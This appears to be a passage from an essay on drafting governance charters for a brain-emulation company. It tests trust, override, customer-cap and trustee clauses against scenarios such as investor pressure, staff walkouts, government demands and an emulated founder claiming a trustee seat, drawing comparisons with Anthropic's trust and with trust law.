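The override threshold depends on who holds the shares. If the company raises $5 billion as in the earlier example, first-round investors hold 21% of the outside Class B shares, second-round investors 32% and third-round investors 47%. The last two groups together hold 79%, so with an 80% threshold they would still need votes from some first-round investors.

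A plain percentage with a two-year holding period is harder to cheat than a rule that limits large investors by counting the square root of each holding. Under the square-root rule, an investor with a million shares would get 1,000 votes. But the same investor could divide the shares among 100 shell companies, each with 10,000 shares and 100 votes, and get 10,000 votes in total.

### Test 1: investors want the trust dissolved

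Suppose the company has raised $2 billion in two rounds and has two years' cash left. A fund offers the next $3 billion, but only if the trust dissolves. The directors cannot accept, because only investors can end the trust, using the override clause. The fund has no vote because it owns no shares yet. Existing investors would need two-thirds of the outside shares, and the second round's investors hold only 60%, so investors from both rounds would have to agree on two occasions and also persuade an enforcer.

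The fund would probably settle for cheaper non-voting shares or walk away. If it walked away, the company would have to shrink and look for other money.

The trust could still lose its shares if the company goes bankrupt. A court can cancel the old shares, including the trust's, and give new ones to the lenders. The trust could reduce this danger by owning the brain scans itself and lending them to the company, but the company's lenders might still get the software and hire the staff.

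### Test 2: staff threaten to follow a dismissed chief executive

Suppose four directors use the board clause to dismiss the chief executive. The cash and staff clause gives the deputy control of the operating passwords within an hour, and all 200 employees receive the board's reasons the same day. A rival offers jobs to everyone who leaves.

Unlike Microsoft in 2023, the rival has no rights to the technology, because the scans clause has kept the scans inside the company. It could hire the engineers but would not get the minds they know how to run. The staff's next share sale also goes ahead whoever is chief executive. Some people would leave, but probably not nearly all of them.

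Even a partial walkout could set the project back years, since so few people know how to do this work. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may hesitate to stop a risky project if its engineers could rebuild it elsewhere. The charter binds only one company, and a rival without such a charter might welcome the work the board wanted to stop.

### Test 3: trustees appoint friends of management for ten years

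All five trustee seats change hands over ten years, but the sitting trustees fill only two of them. Even if both go to friends of the chief executive, those friends need a third seat to control the trust. They could get one by influencing an outside appointer, perhaps an academy whose members want time on the company's machines.

With three trustees' votes, the friends could replace all the trust's directors, but they would need a fourth to sell the voting shares or license a scan. The board would probably be passive and never ask difficult questions.

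The investors' override would not help much. Jesse Fried says in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) that such a power restrains guardians because "they don't want to be thrown out", but investors are unlikely to throw out trustees who let management earn more money. The enforcers would have to act instead, and they would need to prove a breach in court. Friendship with the chief executive is not a breach, so a passive trust could last for years.

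### Test 4: the government demands exclusive use

If a ministry asks for all the company's computing on national security grounds, the directors have to refuse and ask for a formal order, because the use clause caps any customer at 20%. If they give in quietly, either enforcer can sue them and pause the emulations for up to 30 days. A separate rule requires the directors to publish the request within a month, unless the law forbids it, and to contest any order in court.

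This would probably defeat an informal request and might narrow a formal order. The government could still stop buying from the company, but the 20% cap would limit the damage.

A valid law would override the charter. The founders could ask someone abroad to keep one of the keys needed to restart the emulations, so that nobody could restart them just by seizing the building. But that person's own government could demand the key. The charter should not order the company to delete its scans if officials arrive, because deleting them could be a crime and, if emulations are persons, might amount to killing them.

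### Test 5: a founder's emulation claims a trustee's seat

A founder leaves the company, and six years later the academy appoints her as a trustee. In the fourth year of her term she falls ill and has her brain scanned, which destroys it. Her emulation remembers accepting the appointment and asks to serve the remaining six years.

The trustees clause gives seats only to living humans, so her seat is vacant and the academy has 90 days to fill it. A court would probably find the seat vacant even without the clause, because a trustee holds legal title to property and current American law does not treat software as a person.

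The emulation could still advise the new trustee, who might follow everything it said. The clause may also be unjust, because if the emulation is the same person, the trust has dismissed her for having been ill. Four trustees and both enforcers could change the clause once the law recognises emulations, if they also guarded against emulations being copied or paused.

### Rules that preserve mistakes

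The clauses that stop captors would also make the founders' mistakes hard to correct. Suppose the first useful emulation helps only with research into one rare disease, and only one hospital wants it. The 20% cap would leave four-fifths of the machines idle, and a single enforcer could keep the cap in place. Rules that are hard to change also favour whoever held power when the founders wrote them.

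Guardians can also damage their own cause. Ben & Jerry's directors tried to stop sales in the West Bank but, as Fried and Reiter note, ended up with a licensee who could sell there permanently. Fried argues in the Gioino interview that founders must "look beyond who are the people there now" and imagine less agreeable successors. His advice applies to trustees and enforcers as well as investors, so a charter needs some way to correct each of them.

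Staged entrenchment makes the rules harder to change over time. Anthropic's trust could at first elect one of five directors. It was due to gain a second seat in May 2026 or when the company had raised $5 billion, whichever came first, and a third in May 2027 or at $6 billion. The company's lawyers said the majority needed to override the trust would also grow, to reflect "the accumulation of experience", according to Fried and Reiter. But Anthropic raised money faster than experience accumulated, and by February 2026 it was raising $30 billion in one round.

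An emulation company could raise billions decades before it ran a human mind, so the specimen ties its higher threshold to the first human emulation. But investors who wanted the lower threshold could insist that the latest model did not yet count as an emulation. An enforcer should decide whether it does, and the losing side should be able to appeal to a court.

Under scheduled review, a rule lapses on a set date unless someone renews it. Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel recommended this for founders' extra votes in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). They argued that a founder's special skill tends to fade while the voting power remains, and that outside shareholders should decide whether to extend that power.

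Investors seem happy with founder control at first. Lichtenberg cites finance professor Jay Ritter's data on technology companies listed since 1980. Those with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. This may be because good founders are better able to demand extra votes, and three years is too short to test the claim that founders' skill fades.

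A captor can also prepare for a scheduled review, so the default when reviewers cannot agree matters a great deal. Privileges, such as the founders' board seat, should lapse unless someone makes a good case for keeping them. The consent rule should continue, because otherwise a company that wanted to run emulations of people without their consent could end the rule by prolonging the argument.

Courts offer a slower way to correct mistakes. Under the doctrine of cy-près ("as near as possible"), a court can revise a charitable purpose that has become impossible, impracticable or unlawful. The Uniform Trust Code also allows revision when a purpose has become wasteful. After the country abolished slavery, a Massachusetts court in *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867) redirected a bequest for campaigning against slavery to educating freed slaves.

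Judges are less willing to replace a purpose that is merely unwise. Beryl Buck left oil shares worth about $10 million to help needy people and support other good causes in Marin County, one of the richest parts of California. A takeover soon raised their value to more than $250 million. The foundation in charge asked to spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby, but a judge refused in 1986 because the money could still do some good in Marin, even if it might do more elsewhere.

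Cy-près would therefore suit an emulation trust whose purpose was to cure dementia, once a cure existed. It would probably not remove a 20% cap that the company could obey at some cost. Also, because the doctrine developed for charities, the deed of a non-charitable purpose trust should explicitly give the court a similar power. The Cayman Islands' law on STAR trusts already gives courts such a power.

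Making rules hard to change can also shorten their life. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimated that a typical constitution lasts about 19 years, and found that those easier to amend tend to last longer, up to a point. People who cannot amend a constitution may replace it. Investors who cannot replace a company's trust can still withhold money until the trustees give in.

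In the specimen charter, the override threshold should change in stages, because the company will probably have decades of work on animals to find its mistakes. The privileges of founders and governments should expire on a schedule. A court should revise the trust's purpose only after a public hearing in which both enforcers can speak. The customer cap is the hardest case because it is a guess about a market that does not exist yet. A better draft would let four trustees and one enforcer suspend the cap for two years at a time, provided they publish their reasons.

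### Signs that a charter is failing

Outsiders can notice an empty seat more easily than almost any other problem. In 2026, a single empty seat left Anthropic's trust without its board majority for months. Executives gain from a vacancy even if nobody delays filling it on purpose. Several vacancies in a row would suggest that good candidates expect to have no influence.

An unpublished agreement can cancel a publicly stated power. In Anthropic's charter of early 2026, Fried and Reiter found a rule that certain matters might need either the votes of 61% of the directors or the consent of one investor-elected director. These matters were listed in an unpublished investors' agreement. The trust's four directors make up 57% of the seven-member board, so they might have been unable to act alone on those matters. loops found no such rule in a later version. Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that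 "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to publish so little. An emulation company that keeps an agreement about votes secret should at least disclose its terms to both enforcers.

The supervisors' spending and funding can indicate whether they are doing their job. An enforcer that spends almost nothing from its fund is probably not inspecting much. Trustees who rely on the company for their budget may avoid annoying it. As Fried and Reiter understand it, Anthropic's trust depends on the company for a modest sum towards its expenses.

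Unused powers are harder to interpret. Executives may behave well because they know the trustees would act, or the trustees may be too timid to act. Ben & Jerry's had no public fight with Unilever for two decades, yet its directors had at times considered suing. Trustees could make their inaction easier to interpret by publishing each year how many documents they requested, how many the company refused and how many decisions they delayed. If those numbers stay at zero while the company's largest customer is just below its 20% cap, the enforcers should investigate.

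The company could also hold a yearly drill in which an enforcer orders a halt without warning and times how long the machines take to stop. For the first few decades, the machines would be emulating only flies and mice, so the company could discover problems such as an expired enforcer password or an unanswered phone call while the stakes were low.
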